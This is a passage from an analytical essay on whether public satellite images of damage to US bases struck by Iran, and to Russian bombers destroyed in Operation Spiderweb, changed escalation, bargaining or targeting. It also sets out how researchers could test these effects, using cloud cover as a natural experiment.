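There is little sign that public images of damaged American bases led Iran to aim later missiles at weak points the images revealed. Iran already had its own pictures of most of the damage. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the Post that American planners had underestimated how much Iran knew about fixed targets before the war began. Iran did return to bases it had already hit, but it already knew where they were.

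The effect on American basing is also hard to attribute to publicity. Commanders had evacuated most people before the press had any damage to report. Two officials told the Post in May that American forces might never return to the region's bases in large numbers, although nobody had made a final decision. The reason was the danger from missiles and drones, which would have been the same if every picture had stayed secret.

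Publicity may matter more to the host governments and to Congress. A Gulf ruler who privately accepts damage to a foreign base may find it harder to renew the basing agreement after citizens have seen the damage. Democratic lawmakers were investigating why the operations centre in Kuwait where six Americans died had so little overhead protection. Pictures of the site gave outsiders a way to check the military's answers, though the deaths alone would have justified an inquiry.

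There is no clear evidence that the images created pressure to escalate. The United States was already bombing Iran when the first ones appeared, and the most detailed count of the base damage, in a newspaper report, came out a month into the ceasefire. American attacks resumed two months later, so public anger over the report is an unlikely cause.

The renewed fighting also suggests a limit to the bargaining argument. By April both governments probably had a good idea of what Iran had hit at the American bases, and they still went back to war, so uncertainty about that damage is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to a settlement. Disagreement over what each side would tolerate, or doubt that the other would keep its word, is a more likely explanation. The hidden hits on Israeli bases in June 2025 would have been a better test of the argument, because Iran may not have known about all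 of them, but the radar findings appeared only after that war ended.

### Burnt bombers and nuclear risk

Pictures of the bombers that Ukraine destroyed in Operation Spiderweb raised a more serious worry, that publishing humiliating images could make the world less safe by pushing the Kremlin into a more violent response. Russia's long-range bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so an attack on them might look like an attempt to weaken its ability to retaliate.

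Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. It kept attacking Ukraine with missiles and drones, as it had for more than three years, so it is very difficult to tell whether any particular raid was a response to the bombers' destruction. It is even harder to tell whether a raid was a response to pictures of the destroyed bombers, because Russian commanders could count the wrecks on their own airfields and would have known about the losses without satellite images.

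The official reaction fits the argument for secrecy fairly well, because playing down the losses made it easier not to treat the attack as a nuclear matter. Even after satellite images showed the wrecks, the government could keep promising repairs to a domestic audience that saw mostly Russian media. But officials also had reason to play down the losses simply because they were embarrassing, so their statements alone don't show whether they were trying to avoid escalation.

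The images probably added little to the nuclear danger. Most of the bomber fleet survived, and Russia still had nuclear missiles on land and on submarines. The United States, the country Russia would most want to deter, could see the damage with its own satellites. If the attack raised the risk, it did so mainly by destroying aircraft.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The arguments predict different things, though governments keep most of the relevant evidence secret:

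| Explanation | Pattern to look for after similar attacks |
|---|---|
| Shared knowledge ends false hopes | Smaller demands or earlier talks once both sides can see the damage |
| Secrecy lets leaders hold back | More retaliation when images appear before the leader has declared the crisis over |
| Visible weakness invites attack | New strikes on weak points that the enemy could have learned about only from public images |
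| Publicity makes little difference | The same response whether images appear or not |

Journalists look hardest at the most serious attacks, which are also the most likely to provoke a response, so simply comparing publicised attacks with obscure ones would be misleading. Cloud could offer a fairer comparison because it delays optical images for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers could compare strikes followed by clear skies with similar strikes followed by several overcast days. They would have to allow for the weather's effect on air operations and for any radar images, which can be taken through cloud.

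If retaliation followed 30% of the attacks hidden by cloud and 40% of those that satellites could photograph at once, such a study would need about 350 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Limited strikes between states are too rare to provide that many cases, but a long war such as Ukraine's might include enough individual attacks to test for smaller-scale effects, such as a change in where the next missile lands.

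Internal records would be more direct evidence. A target list that cites a newspaper's satellite picture would show that publication had helped an attacker. An order for retaliation signed before the picture appeared would rule out publication as the cause. Carson used declassified records of this kind, but historians waited about half a century for some of those on Korea.

### What commanders already know

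A common objection to this debate is that generals don't learn about damage from the news. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) says that states still rely overwhelmingly on secret intelligence, even though commercial images helped Ukraine plan its operations and win public support abroad. If so, public images affect politics more than they affect which targets militaries choose.

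This is largely right for the United States, but it was less true of Iran in 2020. CBS reports that Iran was collecting commercial satellite photos of Al Asad every day before its attack. McKenzie said he waited to evacuate people until Iran had downloaded the last of them, so that it would aim at a base it believed was full. He estimated that the evacuation saved 100 to 150 Americans from being killed or injured. An expert who works with commercial images told Business Insider (2021) that the story about the timing was questionable. Even so, the purchases suggest that Iran lacked a good alternative to commercial images.

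By 2026 Iran had one. It could have learned a good deal from a picture of a damaged base in 2020 but very little six years later, so the military risk of publishing such a picture depends on which enemy might use it.

Publishing evidence of damage can have a political effect even when leaders already know about the damage. Trump presumably knew, or could have found out, that the dome at Al Udeid was gone. Once AP had published the images, the Pentagon had to confirm the hit or deny something that anyone could see. For Carson's argument, losing the option to say nothing matters more than anything Iran learned from the images.

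### Hours instead of weeks

Faster checking changes which decisions the public can influence. The Al Udeid images appeared too late to affect the ceasefire. If a newspaper had published them on the first evening, Trump would have had to defend his account of the attack while he was still arranging the truce. He might have dismissed the damage as minor because it was limited to one dome, or felt obliged to show strength.

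Showing damage quickly can also calm a crisis when it is less severe than rumoured. At Al Asad, the same-day pictures showed only a handful of damaged buildings. Iran's claim to have smashed Al Udeid could have frightened people for weeks if nobody had been able to check it.

But images published quickly are often interpreted quickly, and the interpretation may be wrong. On the day of the Al Asad attack, Tom Karako of CSIS told NPR that Iran seemed to have deliberately avoided areas where people lived. Williams at first agreed, but changed his mind a month later because the missiles had hit sleeping quarters and had come in waves that could have caught soldiers leaving their shelters. If his later view is right, the early images helped to calm the crisis partly because experts misread them.

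Fast checks may also change what governments choose to say. An official who expects a satellite picture by the afternoon has little to gain from claiming that every missile missed. Saying that the base is "fully operational" or that nobody was hurt is safer, because an image can seldom disprove either claim. When the course of a crisis depends on whether anyone has died, as it did in January 2020, the most important fact would still come from the government.
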